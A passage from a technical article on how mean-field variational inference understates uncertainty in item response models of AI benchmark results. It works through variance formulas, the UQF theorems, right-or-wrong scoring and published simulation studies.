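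The variances don't depend on the results or the other factors, so they are final after the first pass. The means can take much longer. Suppose the starting abilities are on average one logit too high. The first update then puts mu one logit too low, which leaves the new abilities 40/41 of a logit too high on average. Each pass removes only 1/41 of the error, so halving it takes about 28 passes. The sum mu + theta_i is nearly right from the first pass, and only the split between mu and the average ability is slow to settle. Goplerud and colleagues prove that slow convergence and understated variance occur together for normal posteriors in general.

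The exact variance of a model's level, mu + theta_i, has two parts. The first is the uncertainty about the average level of the 20 models. The average of the whole table equals this average level, minus the average difficulty of the 200 items, plus the average noise. We can't tell from the results whether these items are harder than others of their kind, because a higher mu with harder items would produce the same table. The average level therefore has variance t2_b/J + s2/(IJ).

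The second part is the uncertainty about how far model i is from the average of the 20. Difficulty cancels here, since all the models answered the same items, and the variance is (1 - 1/I)/A. The two parts are independent, so

exact variance of mu + theta_i = t2_b/J + s2/(IJ) + (1 - 1/I)/A = 0.0200 + 0.0013 + 0.0232 = 0.0444

mean-field variance of mu + theta_i = s2/(IJ) + 1/A = 0.0013 + 0.0244 = 0.0256

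The exact variance of mu alone is larger still. Because mu is the average of the population from which the models came, its variance must account for the chance that these 20 models are better or worse than that average. This adds t2_theta/I, for a total of 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.00125 = 0.07125.

| Quantity | Exact standard deviation | Mean-field standard deviation | Exact variance divided by mean-field variance |
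|---|---|---|---|
| mu | 0.267 | 0.035 | 57 |
| Ability of one model, theta_i | 0.271 | 0.156 | 3.0 |
| Level of one model, mu + theta_i | 0.211 | 0.160 | 1.7 |
| Difference between two models | 0.221 | 0.221 | 1 |
| Difficulty of one item, b_j | 0.504 | 0.485 | 1.1 |

A nominal 95% interval for a model's level covers the true value 86% of the time. For mu, coverage is 20%.

The approximation is good by the criterion that the algorithm optimises, with a total KL divergence of 3.3, or 0.015 for each of the 221 unknowns. Margossian and Saul found an extreme case of the same effect, in which all unknowns have the same positive correlation with one another. As the number of unknowns grows, the divergence per unknown goes to zero, but every variance remains too small by a constant factor. A small divergence per unknown therefore doesn't guarantee accurate error bars. In practice, the analyst sees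 only the ELBO and can't work out the divergence from it.

### Levels lose the item-sampling variance, and differences lose nothing

The variance missing from a model's level is

t2_b/J - 1/(I × A) = 0.0200 - 0.0012 = 0.0188

Almost all of the variance that a mean-field approximation leaves out is t2_b/J, the item-sampling variance. The approximation computes the uncertainty about mu as though every difficulty were known exactly, and if the difficulties were known, the choice of benchmark items would add no uncertainty.

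A model's level on the 200 tested items alone is mu + theta_i minus their average difficulty, and its exact standard deviation is 0.156. The mean-field approximation gives nearly the same standard deviation, 0.160, for the model's level on all items of this kind. So an analyst who treats items as random to measure what NIST calls generalized accuracy gets an error bar that is about right for benchmark accuracy. The output doesn't reveal this, because t2_b is still in the statistical model and the fit may even estimate it well.

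The missing variance matters when an evaluator compares a model with a fixed threshold. Suppose the model's estimated level is 0.35 logits above the threshold. The mean-field interval of ±0.31 excludes the threshold, but the exact interval of ±0.41 includes it.

Repeated attempts widen the gap between the mean-field and exact standard deviations. If each model makes five attempts at every item and there is no interaction between models and items, averaging the attempts cuts the noise variance from 5 to 1. The mean-field standard deviation of a level falls from 0.160 to 0.072, but the exact one falls only from 0.211 to 0.158, because more attempts at the same items give no information about other items. The mean-field 95% intervals then cover the true level 63% of the time.

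The mean-field approximation does not change the uncertainty in differences between models. In a complete matrix, mu and the item difficulties cancel when one row is subtracted from another, so knowing them would not make the difference more precise. Both methods give a variance of 2/A, which shrinkage makes slightly smaller than the 2 × s2/J from the earlier formula.

Mean-field error bars are more useful than exact ones when a leaderboard reader compares two models on a complete matrix by combining their error bars as if they were independent. With the exact standard deviations of 0.211, this gives a standard deviation of 0.298 for the difference, about a third too large, because it counts the shared item-sampling variance twice. With the mean-field standard deviations, it gives 0.226, which is almost exactly right.

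Mean-field even overstates the variance of some combinations of the unknowns. The average level of the 20 models on these 200 items has an exact posterior standard deviation of 0.035, but mean-field gives 0.060. The exact value is smaller because the table measures this average directly, so errors in mu, the abilities and the difficulties offset one another. Mean-field treats those errors as independent and misses the offset.

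*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in linear regression with normal noise, the ratios of mean-field to exact variance along the principal axes of the exact posterior average exactly 1. So if mean-field understates the variance along some axes, it must overstate it along others. The paper also proves that, when all coefficients have the same prior variance, mean-field on average overstates, or at best matches, the variance of predictions for data like the training data.

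The same thing happens in the response matrix, even though its prior variances are unequal. The expected score of a tested model on a tested item has a standard deviation of 0.511 under mean-field and 0.508 under the exact posterior. Predicting a few held-out results from the same matrix would therefore not expose the missing item-sampling variance, since those results are for items already used in the fit. A test would have to hold out whole items and predict a model's level on them.

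### Keeping only the dependence on mu

The factorization can be relaxed in one place. Goplerud and colleagues propose a partially factorized approximation, which here takes the form

q(mu, theta, b) = q(mu | theta, b) × q(theta) × q(b)

Now mu can depend on everything else, while abilities and difficulties stay independent of each other. In effect, the analyst integrates mu out of the posterior, applies the mean-field approximation to what is left, and then adds mu back.

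For a complete matrix with normal noise, the result is exact. In the log posterior, the coefficient that links theta_i with b_j is 1/s2. Integrating out mu adds a second link between them, because mu is tied to both. Its size is

(J/s2) × (I/s2) / (IJ/s2) = 1/s2

and it has the opposite sign, so the two cancel. Once mu can take any value, the average of the whole table carries no information about abilities or difficulties. Only differences between rows and differences between columns do, and in a complete table neither kind affects the other. Abilities and difficulties are then truly independent, and assuming so costs nothing. The standard deviations are the exact ones again, 0.267 for mu and 0.211 for a model's level.

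The abilities have to stay in one factor, though. With mu integrated out, any two abilities have a correlation of 2/3, since they share the uncertainty about where the average of the 20 models lies in its population. Splitting q(theta) into 20 independent factors would bring back part of the error.

Another compromise is to put mu in the same factor as one of the two groups, and the choice of group matters a great deal.

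| Approximation | Standard deviation of a model's level |
|---|---|
| q(mu) × q(theta) × q(b) | 0.160 |
| q(mu, theta) × q(b) | 0.156 |
| q(mu, b) × q(theta) | 0.214 |
| q(mu \| theta, b) × q(theta) × q(b) | 0.211 (exact) |

Grouping mu with the difficulties keeps the item-sampling variance, but grouping it with the abilities loses all of it. Menictas and colleagues test a compromise that groups the fixed effects, including the intercept mu, with whichever random effects are more numerous. A typical AI benchmark has more items than models, so this rule groups mu with the difficulties, which is the right choice for levels. On a leaderboard with thousands of models and a few hundred items, the rule would group mu with the abilities and make the error bars on the models' levels too small.

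### Unknown variances and few models

These exact results hold only with normal noise, a complete matrix and known variances. Missing entries and right-or-wrong scoring change the numbers. Right-or-wrong scoring also means the posterior is not exactly normal, so even the means may not be exact.

Unknown variances cause an error of a different kind. The partially factorized method of Goplerud and colleagues and all three factorizations that Menictas and colleagues compare still put the variance components in factors of their own:

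q(mu, theta, b) × q(s2, t2_theta, t2_b)

In the exact posterior, the abilities and t2_theta depend on each other. If t2_theta is small, the models' true abilities must lie close together and mu must be close to their average. If t2_theta is large, the abilities can be far apart and mu is less certain. Instead of treating these cases separately, the factorized fit updates the abilities using a single compromise value of t2_theta, ignoring the uncertainty about that value. This matters little with hundreds of models, because the data determine t2_theta well, but it matters more with five, because the data leave t2_theta very uncertain.

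The posterior can be calculated exactly in a small case where five models have attempted so many items that their levels are known perfectly, and only mu and t2_theta are unknown. With a flat prior on mu and a prior proportional to 1/t2_theta on the variance, the exact posterior for mu is a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. Solving the mean-field updates gives a normal distribution with the same centre and a standard deviation of S/√5, where S is the standard deviation of the five levels.

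| Number of models | Exact 95% interval, in units of S/√I | Mean-field 95% interval | Coverage of the mean-field interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±2.78 | ±1.96 | 88% |
| 20 | ±2.09 | ±1.96 | 93% |

Keeping the dependence between mu, abilities and difficulties would not help here, as the fit would still separate mu from t2_theta.

The error also affects individual abilities through shrinkage. In the earlier example, a model's own results put it 2 logits above the mean with a standard error of 0.5. Its estimate after shrinkage is 1.33 if t2_theta is 0.5, 1.60 if it is 1, and 1.78 if it is 2. If these three values are equally plausible, the correct standard deviation for the ability is 0.48, because it includes the spread between the three estimates. A fit that fixes t2_theta at 1 gives 0.45. With 100 items the gap nearly disappears, because shrinkage is slight for any of these values.

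Mean-field can also be overconfident about t2_theta itself. Han and Yang (2019), in *Statistical Inference in Mean-field Variational Bayes*, prove that in large samples the approximation gives a parameter the variance it would have if the latent effects, here the abilities, had been observed. The centre of the approximation is still accurate, because its distance from the maximum likelihood estimate shrinks faster than the standard error. The theorem assumes that each observation has its own latent effect, independent of the others. Models that share items violate this assumption, but the theorem applies if we take the difficulties as known and treat each model's row of responses as one observation.

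Let v be the error variance of one model's ability from its own results, s2/J in the normal case. The approximate variance of the estimate of t2_theta is then

exact: 2 × (t2_theta + v)^2 / I

mean-field: 2 × t2_theta^2 / I

The exact variance is only 5% larger than the mean-field variance with 200 items (v = 0.025), but four times as large with five items (v = 1). This ratio doesn't depend on the number of models, but the difference matters more when there are few models, because t2_theta is then already uncertain.

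Simulation results are broadly consistent with this. Menictas and colleagues simulated groups of 100 and 20 with ten observations in every cell, so the data measured each random effect well. All three of their factorizations approximated the posteriors of the variance components accurately, even though the full factorization greatly underestimated the intercept's variance. Giordano and colleagues simulated 30 random effects with about ten observations each, and mean-field poorly estimated the parameter for the spread of the random effects in many of their simulations. *Variational Inference for Fully Bayesian Hierarchical Linear Models* (2025) likewise reports that variances tend to be too small, particularly for variance components and random effects.

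AI benchmarks usually include too few models to estimate t2_theta well. With 200 items, the difficulties determine t2_b to within about 10%, as long as enough models attempted each item. In an evaluation of five frontier agents on a dozen expensive tasks, neither t2_theta nor t2_b is estimated well, but the fit treats both as almost exactly known.

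## Does the error grow with more items, missing results or right-or-wrong scoring?

In the complete table of 20 models and 200 items, the mean-field approximation understated the variance of a model's level 1.7-fold but got the variance of the gap between two models right. Goplerud and colleagues prove how the error depends on the size of the table and on which cells are filled. Right-or-wrong scoring adds a second error, which their theorems do not cover.

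### The worst combination of unknowns

Goplerud and colleagues measure accuracy with the uncertainty quantification fraction (UQF). This is the smallest ratio of approximate to exact variance across all linear combinations of the unknowns, such as one ability minus another. For a normal posterior, the UQF is never above 1. A UQF of 0.5 means that the approximation gives half the correct variance for some combination and at least half for every other.

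Theorem 2 gives an upper limit on the UQF of the full mean-field approximation, in which mu, the abilities and the difficulties are all independent. The limit depends on two numbers between 0 and 1:

r_theta = t2_theta / (t2_theta + s2/(average number of results per model))

r_b = t2_b / (t2_b + s2/(average number of results per item))

UQF ≤ 1 - square root of the larger of r_theta and r_b

These are the multipliers from the shrinkage formula. A multiplier near 1 means that the estimates of ability (or difficulty) are precise enough to need little shrinkage, so the worst-case error grows as the data become more informative.

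With 20 models, 200 items, s2 = 5, t2_theta = 1 and t2_b = 4, r_theta is 1/1.025 = 0.976 and r_b is 4/4.25 = 0.941. The limit is 1 - √0.976 = 0.012, so the approximation understates the variance of some combination by a factor of at least 81.

That combination is the overall level mu minus the average of one group of effects, here the abilities. Few readers of a leaderboard need this quantity, which is not a gap between models. The table gives precise information about the sum of mu and the 20 models' average ability, but almost no information about how to split that sum between them. The exact standard deviation of mu minus the average ability is 0.47, while the mean-field approximation gives 0.05, a 90-fold error in the variance.

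For a complete table, the mean-field approximation gives exactly the right variance for 218 of the 221 independent combinations of the unknowns, including the difference between any two models' abilities and between any two items' difficulties. The other three combinations all involve mu, the average ability and the average difficulty. The approximation understates the variance of one 92-fold and of another 22-fold, and overstates the variance of the third 2.9-fold.

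*CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a large analysis-of-variance design. Mean-field error bars are too wide for one combination of the unknowns, too narrow for another, and correct in the limit for the remaining combinations that spread over many unknowns. The UQF records only the smallest ratio, so it does not capture the kind of overstated uncertainty that Odgers and colleagues describe.

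### More items and more attempts

In *Can We Trust Complex Statistical Models?*, a Bocconi University article about this work, Costa writes that the underestimation gets worse with more data or more variables, which is true for the UQF but not for every error bar. The table below gives the exact variance divided by the mean-field variance for 20 models and complete tables of results of different sizes.

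| Items | Worst combination: minimum from Theorem 2 | Worst combination: actual | mu | Level of one model | Gap between two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33 | 36 | 21 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 200 | 81 | 92 | 57 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 801 | 810 | 417 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 200, with five attempts at each | 401 | 456 | 281 | 4.8 | 1 |

The error in mu grows because the exact and approximate variances fall at different rates. Jiang, Wand and Ghosh (2025), in *Precise Asymptotics for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects*, prove that in large tables with every cell filled, the variance of the estimated overall level approaches

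t2_theta/I + t2_b/J

This is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 in the 200-item example, where the exact figure is 0.07125. It falls only when the table gains rows and columns, and more results in the same cells leave it unchanged. The mean-field variance, by contrast, is s2 divided by the total number of results, so every extra result reduces it. *Increasing Dimension Asymptotics for Two-Way Crossed Mixed Effect Models* (Lyu, Sisson and Welsh, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a model that includes an interaction between rows and columns and doesn't assume normal distributions. Information about the population of rows grows with the number of rows, and the same holds for columns.

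For a model's level, by contrast, the exact variance with many items is close to (t2_b + s2)/J and the mean-field variance is close to s2 × (1 + 1/I)/J. Both are inversely proportional to the number of items, so their ratio settles at about 1.7. The intervals become narrower but still cover the true level only about 86% of the time.

Repeated attempts do make this ratio worse, because they leave the omitted item-sampling variance unchanged.

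This matters to an evaluator deciding how to spend money on more tests. Suppose each of the 20 models can make 1,000 attempts, either one at each of 1,000 items or five at each of 200, and models and items don't interact. The exact standard deviation of a model's level is 0.095 with 1,000 items and 0.158 with 200. Mean-field gives 0.072 in both cases, so an evaluator who relied on its error bars would see no benefit in writing 800 new items.

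### Why a poor approximation is also slow to compute

Theorem 1 shows that the speed of coordinate ascent depends on the UQF. Suppose the algorithm picks one of K factors at random for each update, and count K updates as one cycle. After t cycles, the expected distance between the current ELBO and its maximum is at most

(1 - UQF/K)^(K × t) × the distance at the start

and from the worst starting points it is at least the same expression with 2 × K × t in the exponent. The number of cycles needed is therefore roughly proportional to 1/UQF.

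With 200 items, the UQF is 0.0108 and K is 3. Each cycle removes at least about 1.1% of the remaining distance on average, and at most about 2.2% from a bad start. Halving the distance from such a start therefore takes between 32 and 64 cycles. With 2,000 items, it takes nearly nine times as many.

When the variance components are known, running the algorithm for longer corrects only the means, so stopping too early adds an error in the means to the error in the variances. If the analyst stops when a cycle raises the ELBO by less than 0.01 and the UQF is 0.0108, the ELBO can still be 0.01/0.0108, or about 0.9, below its maximum. For a normal posterior with a remaining gap of g, the estimated mean of some combination of parameters can be off by √(2g) standard deviations of the exact posterior, which is about 1.4 here. Goplerud and colleagues use a threshold of one millionth, which reduces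 this error to about 0.01 standard deviations.

Slow convergence is therefore a useful warning, but it does not show which quantities are affected. In the complete table, the gaps between models are right even though convergence is slow.

### When two models attempt different items

Missing results can make even the gaps between models wrong. Suppose two models each attempt 100 items and have none in common, with s2 = 5, t2_b = 4 and t2_theta = 1 as before. Item difficulty no longer cancels when we subtract one model's average from the other's, because one model may have had the harder set.

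The average score of each model has an error variance of (4 + 5)/100 = 0.09, so the difference between the two averages has 0.18. The prior variance of the ability gap is 2. Combining the two sources of information gives

exact variance of the gap = 1/(1/2 + 1/0.18) = 0.165

mean-field variance of the gap = 2/(100/5 + 1) = 0.095

The standard deviations are 0.41 and 0.31, and a nominal 95% interval from the mean-field fit covers the true gap 86% of the time. The mean-field fit does not account for the possibility that the two sets of items differ in average difficulty.

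The error shrinks as the models share more items.

| Items shared, out of 100 per model | Exact standard deviation of the gap | Mean-field standard deviation | Coverage of "95%" intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 86% |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 95% |

The mean-field figure is the same in every row because it depends only on how many items each model attempted, not on which ones. The error bars on a leaderboard would therefore look equally good for two models whether they attempted all the same items or had none in common.

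The partially factorized approximation, which lets mu depend on everything else, was exact for the complete table. Here it also gives 0.31. Mu affects both models equally and cancels from the gap between them, so keeping its dependences can't help. The approximation would need to keep the dependence between each model's ability and the difficulties of the items it attempted.

### How well the shared items connect the models

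Theorem 3 gives the UQF of the partially factorized approximation for any pattern of filled cells, provided that every model has the same number of results and every item has the same number of results:

UQF = 1 - √(r_theta × r_b × lambda)

The new quantity, lambda, measures how poorly the filled cells connect the models. It comes from a random walk over the table, in which each round moves from a model to a random item that it attempted, then to a random model that attempted that item. Lambda is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of probabilities for moving from one model to another in one round. The larger lambda is, the longer the walk's position depends on where it started. In a complete table, the walk is equally likely to be at any model after one round, so lambda is 0 and the UQF is 1. If the table splits into separate blocks, the walk can never leave the block where it started,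 and lambda is 1.

This example again has 20 models and 200 items, but each model attempts only 100 items and 10 models attempt each item, so half the cells are filled. The models form two groups of ten, and each group has 100 "home" items. The next table varies how many of each model's 100 items come from its own group's set.

| Home items | Items from the other set | lambda | UQF | Understatement for the worst combination |
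|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 12.5-fold |
| 90 | 10 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 3.8-fold |
| 50, chosen at random | 50, chosen at random | about 0.17 or less | about 0.62 or more | about 1.6-fold or less |

In the first row, the results cannot show whether one group has both abler models and harder items than the other. The worst combination is the sum of these differences in ability and difficulty. The approximation is less wrong about the gap between two models from different groups, giving a standard deviation of 0.31 when the exact value is 0.38. For two models in the same group, both values are 0.31 because the models attempted the same items.

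Swapping ten items per model reduces the worst error from 12.5-fold to 3.8-fold. An evaluator can calculate lambda before running any tests, because it depends only on which cells will be filled.

The last row uses a graph theory result from Brito, Dumitriu and Harris (2018), *Spectral gap in random bipartite biregular graphs and applications*. They study random networks with two kinds of node, in which all nodes of the same kind have the same number of links. A response matrix is such a network if models and items are the nodes and each filled cell is a link. They prove that large random networks of this type are almost certain to be nearly as well connected as any network with so few links can be.

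Theorem 4 applies this to the partially factorized approximation. As a randomly filled table grows, the UQF stays above a fixed limit, even if each model attempts only a fixed number of items. The limit approaches 1 as the numbers of items per model and models per item increase. Goplerud and colleagues give it as

UQF ≥ 1 - (1/√(items per model) + 1/√(models per item))^(1/2)

apart from an error that vanishes in large tables. With 100 items per model and 10 models per item, this is 0.35. The formula is correct but more cautious than it needs to be. The bound from Brito and colleagues applies to the square root of lambda, and the proof of Theorem 4 uses it as a bound on lambda itself. Without the outer square root, the limit rises to 0.58. Both are statements about very large tables, so they are only a rough guide for 20 models.

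The UQF of full mean-field, by contrast, falls towards zero whenever the number of results per model or per item keeps growing, whether or not the cells are filled at random (Theorem 2).

A leaderboard where old models attempted old items and new models attempted new ones is closer to the first row of the table than to the last. Lambda can be close to 1 even if a few shared items connect the two groups.

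Nested effects cause the same problem. Suppose an evaluator gives each subject its own effect and lets the items vary around it, as exchangeability within groups requires. Each item belongs to one subject, so the network of subjects and items splits into separate pieces and lambda is 1. Take 200 items in ten subjects, 20 results per item, s2 = 5, and variances of 1 between subjects and 4 between items within a subject. If the abilities are known, Theorem 3 gives a UQF of 0.036, a 28-fold error for the worst combination, despite the dependence on mu. The results show the total of a subject's effect and its items' average deviation, but not how to divide that total between the two. Goplerud and colleagues therefore recommend letting the subject effects depend on the other unknowns too. The same advice applies to Bulut's split of agent ability, where each pair effect belongs to one model and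 one scaffold.

Theorem 1 holds for any normal posterior. Theorem 2 allows any number of factors and unequal numbers of results per model or item. Theorems 3 and 4 hold only for two factors and a balanced table, with mu as the only unknown that may depend on the rest. Theorem 4 also requires random filling. Because of the two-factor limit, Theorems 3 and 4 don't cover a model with separate effects for AI model, scaffold and item, so the subject example had to take the abilities as known.

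Theorems 2 to 4 also treat s2, t2_theta and t2_b as fixed, so they leave out the overconfidence about variance components that arises with few models. This overconfidence adds to the errors above.

### Right-or-wrong answers

With right-or-wrong scoring, the log-probability of a result is no longer quadratic in ability and difficulty, so the coordinate updates for the abilities are no longer normal distributions. Goplerud and colleagues make them normal again with Pólya-Gamma augmentation, which adds an unknown, omega, for each answer. If omega were known, the answer would carry the same information about the logit as a continuous score with noise variance 1/omega, so a larger omega means a more informative answer.

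The variational approximation treats the omegas as independent of the abilities and difficulties. Its updates replace each omega with its average,

weight of an answer = tanh(c/2) / (2c)

where c is the root mean square of the logit under the current approximation. For a logit that the data determine well, c is close to the logit's absolute size.

The true information an answer carries about the logit is the curvature of the log-likelihood, p × (1 - p), where p is the chance of success. The variational approximation's value matches this when p is 50%, and the two differ more as the item becomes very easy or very hard for the model. The standard errors in the table are for a model that attempts 100 items of the same known difficulty, with a weak prior.

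| Logit | Chance of success | True information, p(1 - p) | Weight in the approximation | Correct standard error | Reported standard error | Approximate coverage of "95%" intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 95% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.231 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 93% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.190 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 85% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.151 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 72% |

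Negative logits give the same figures, so the problem is the same for items a model almost always fails as for items it almost always solves. At a logit of 3 or -3, the approximation treats each answer as more than three times as informative as it is.

The cause is again a missing dependence. For a given logit, the true information equals

average of omega - logit^2 × variance of omega

At a logit of 3, the curvature of the log-likelihood is 0.151 - 9 × 0.0117 = 0.045. The approximation keeps the first term and drops the second because it treats omega as known. Goplerud and colleagues note that it is equivalent to an older and popular method for logistic models, the tangent bound of Jaakkola and Jordan. That method replaces the log-likelihood with a quadratic that touches it at two logits, c and -c, and lies below it elsewhere. To stay below the log-likelihood, the quadratic must bend at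 least as sharply as the log-likelihood does where they touch. A sharper bend gives a narrower interval.

For any given model, a real benchmark mixes easy, hard and well-matched items. If difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 logits, as in the earlier examples, the reported standard error is about 14% too small for an average model. It is about 21% too small for a model 2 logits above the average, because more of the items are too easy for it. The 95% intervals for these two models contain the true ability about 91% and 88% of the time, respectively. The strongest models on a leaderboard, which are usually the ones readers want to compare, therefore get the least reliable intervals.

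The approximation now understates the uncertainty in the gap between two models even when the table is complete. For two average models that attempt the same 200 items, with the difficulties known, the correct standard deviation of the gap is 0.26, but the approximation gives 0.22.

Adding more items of the same kind narrows the interval but leaves it too narrow by the same percentage, because the true information and the reported information grow in the same proportion. The same is true of repeated attempts. Replacing very easy and very hard items with ones better matched to the model's ability helps, because those items are more informative and the approximation weights them more accurately.

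Letting mu depend on the other unknowns does not remove this error. Theorems 2 to 4 hold the omega weights fixed and compare the approximation with the posterior those weights imply. A UQF of 1 from Theorem 3 therefore means only that the approximation is exact for those weights, which may themselves be too large. The balance condition is also harder to meet with right-or-wrong answers, because it requires every item to have the same total weight, and a very hard item has less weight than a moderately hard one even when the same models attempt both. Goplerud and colleagues call the condition less realistic in this setting and leave the unbalanced case to future work.

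## What have tests of variational methods found?

A variational fit can be wrong because the optimiser stopped before reaching the best approximation, because the priors pulled the estimates away from the true values, or because the factorization made the posterior too narrow. When the posterior is normal and the variances are known, factorization leaves the means correct, so a test that only compares estimates with true values can miss the narrowing. Most tests of variational item response models make only this comparison. The tests that compare posterior widths come mainly from general statistics and voter surveys.

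### Crossed random effects

Menictas and colleagues compared the widths of variational and MCMC posteriors for the overall intercept and slope on 100 simulated data sets. Each data set held 20,000 continuous scores covering every combination of 100 levels of one factor and 20 of the other. The levels differed in their average score and in how strongly the score depended on a predictor. The variational fits used three factorizations. Full factorization gave variances that were much too low. Grouping the overall intercept and slope with the effects of the 100-level factor gave better results, and grouping them with the effects of both factors gave posteriors that agreed very well with MCMC.

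The formulas for a complete response matrix show how large these errors should be. The table gives the results for the intercept, calculated with the true variances from the simulation.

| What the intercept may depend on | Standard deviation | Coverage of "95%" intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 0.008 | 9% |
| The 100-level factor | 0.068 | 66% |
| Both factors (exact if the variances are known) | 0.140 | 95% |

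The middle row leaves out the larger source of uncertainty, the 20-level factor, which contributes 0.015 to the intercept's variance, compared with 0.005 from the 100-level factor.

The intercept corresponds to mu on a benchmark, so these results confirm the error in mu. They provide less evidence about the error in a single model's level, which is smaller.

Goplerud and colleagues tested variational methods on tables that look more like real data. They left 90% of the cells empty at random, estimated the variances along with the other parameters, and increased the numbers of rows and columns together from 32 to 1,024. They averaged the results over 100 simulated data sets, for both continuous and right-or-wrong scores.

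They measured the UQF, the smallest ratio of approximate to exact variance across combinations of the unknowns, using MCMC samples in place of the exact posterior. Searching some 2,000 unknowns for the combination with the smallest ratio would tend to pick out sampling noise, so they searched with four fifths of the samples and measured the ratio on the remaining fifth.

As the tables grew, the UQF fell for full mean-field and rose for the partially factorized approximation. The theorems predict this pattern, although the simulation doesn't meet some of their assumptions. If rows, columns and noise all have variance 1, the theorems would give a UQF for the largest table below 0.005 for full mean-field and near 0.8 for the partially factorized approximation. Both approximations did worse with right-or-wrong scores.

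Goplerud and colleagues suspect the Pólya-Gamma augmentation, which treats answers to very easy and very hard items as too informative. A comparison with ADVI supports them. ADVI is a variational routine in Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian statistics. It fits normal distributions without this augmentation, and by default it treats all unknowns as independent. With continuous scores, ADVI did about as badly as full mean-field. With right-or-wrong scores, it beat all the augmented methods on small tables but fell behind the partially factorized approximation as the tables grew. So the augmentation can do more harm than the factorization, but only on small tables.

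The same paper also tests variational methods on real data from surveys of voter turnout in the 2004 and 2008 American elections. Each survey had about 75,000 weighted responses from 4,080 types of voter, defined by age, ethnicity, income and state. Goplerud and colleagues fitted nine models, from a simple one with 70 fixed and random effects to one with 3,859, and used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), an efficient form of MCMC, as the reference. The UQF of full mean-field was close to zero for all nine models.

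The errors went in both directions. Full mean-field understated the variance for rare types of voter and greatly overstated it for common ones.

The partially factorized approximation estimated turnout by state well even in the most complex model, provided that main effects such as state and income could depend on the interactions built from them. This supports the advice to treat subject effects on a benchmark the same way. The approximation was still inaccurate for some rare types in the three most complex models. It took about 1.5 minutes to fit the most complex model, compared with 20 minutes for a fit that kept all the dependences among the fixed and random effects.

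For the turnout estimates, Goplerud and colleagues measured accuracy by how much the approximate and exact posteriors overlap:

accuracy = 1 - (1/2) × integral of |q(x) - p(x)|

The score is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. It can look reassuring even when the intervals are poor. A normal approximation with the right centre and half the correct standard deviation scores 0.68. In the table of 20 models and 200 items, the mean-field posterior for a model's level would score 0.87, although its 95% intervals cover the true level only 86% of the time.

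### Item response models in educational testing

Psychometricians have mostly tested whether variational methods recover the right values. *Evaluating Stan’s Variational Bayes Algorithm for Estimating Multidimensional IRT Models* (*Psych*, 2022) tested ADVI on 2PL models in which each student has two or four abilities, such as reading and mathematics. The study covered 18 combinations of 5,000 to 150,000 students, 20 or 50 items per ability, and correlations of 0 or 0.75 between abilities. It used 100 simulated data sets for each combination and compared ADVI with MCMC and marginal maximum likelihood on some of them.

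Only the estimates of item difficulty were reliable throughout. Estimates of discrimination were too low, by less than 10% with two abilities and by more with four. When the true correlation between abilities was 0.75, estimates of it were too low by just over 10% to 28%, and adding students did not noticeably help.

Factorization can cause such a bias. A student who is better at science than the answers suggest is probably also better at mathematics than they suggest. Mean-field drops this link from each student's posterior, which lowers the estimated correlation. To show how much of the bias this explains, the third column gives the result of a perfectly optimised mean-field fit in a simplified case. This case has known item parameters and normal noise, and its items measure each ability about as precisely as those in the study.

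| Abilities and items | True correlation | Perfectly optimised mean-field | ADVI in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 abilities, 50 items each | 0.75 | 0.73 | about 0.67 |
| 4 abilities, 20 items each | 0.75 | 0.69 | about 0.54 |

Factorization accounts for less than half of the bias in either row. The rest probably comes largely from the optimiser. ADVI estimates the slope of the ELBO from random samples, so each step is noisy and the algorithm can stop in different places. With four abilities, 20 items for each and 5,000 students, ADVI's estimated correlations typically varied by 0.090 from one data set to the next, compared with less than 0.020 for MCMC and maximum likelihood. If ADVI always reached its optimum, its estimates should vary about as little as those from the other two methods.

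The bias can change a substantive conclusion. The study also fitted the answers of 35,922 Spanish students in PISA 2018, an international school test. The estimated correlation between science and mathematics ability was about 0.81 with both MCMC and maximum likelihood, but 0.42 with ADVI. ADVI took 16 minutes, maximum likelihood 5 hours and MCMC 21 hours. Each student had answered only about 55 of the 445 items, across up to three subjects, and in the simulations the bias was worst with few items per ability. An evaluator who uses ADVI to estimate AI models' separate abilities in coding, mathematics and refusals could likewise underestimate how closely those abilities are related.

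The study checked the posterior as a whole with a diagnostic called Pareto k, which measures how unevenly samples from the approximation must be reweighted to match the exact posterior. Stan warns when k is above 0.7, and it did so for every data set. But the difficulty estimates in those fits were accurate, so the warning does not identify which estimates are wrong. The study did not compare the widths of intervals.

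In *Fitting Bayesian Item Response Theory Models Using Deep Learning Computational Frameworks* (2026), Luo, Han and He compared HMC with variational inference on simulated tests of one or more abilities, using the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow. Both methods had low bias and low mean squared error in low-dimensional settings. In higher dimensions, they found that variational inference "might underestimate aspects of posterior uncertainty". They still recommend it to analysts who need speed.

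The low-dimensional result is encouraging for point estimates, but it does not show that variational error bars are reliable for benchmarks. A Rasch model with one ability per AI model is low-dimensional in this sense, yet the mean-field approximation still leaves out the variance from sampling items.

*Variational Item Response Theory* (Wu, Davis and colleagues, 2020) reports the most favourable results. Its method, VIBO, is amortized, meaning it trains one neural network to turn any person's answers into an approximate posterior for ability, instead of fitting a separate posterior for each person. The network also receives the item parameters, so this posterior can depend on item difficulty.

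Wu and colleagues simulated two-parameter logistic (2PL) data with 100 to about 1.5 million people and 10 to about 6,000 items. VIBO recovered abilities and predicted held-out answers about as well as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), except when there were only about 100 people, too few to train its network. They put the minimum at around 500 people, and most AI benchmarks have fewer models than that. With the largest number of people, HMC took 217 hours and VIBO took 800 seconds.

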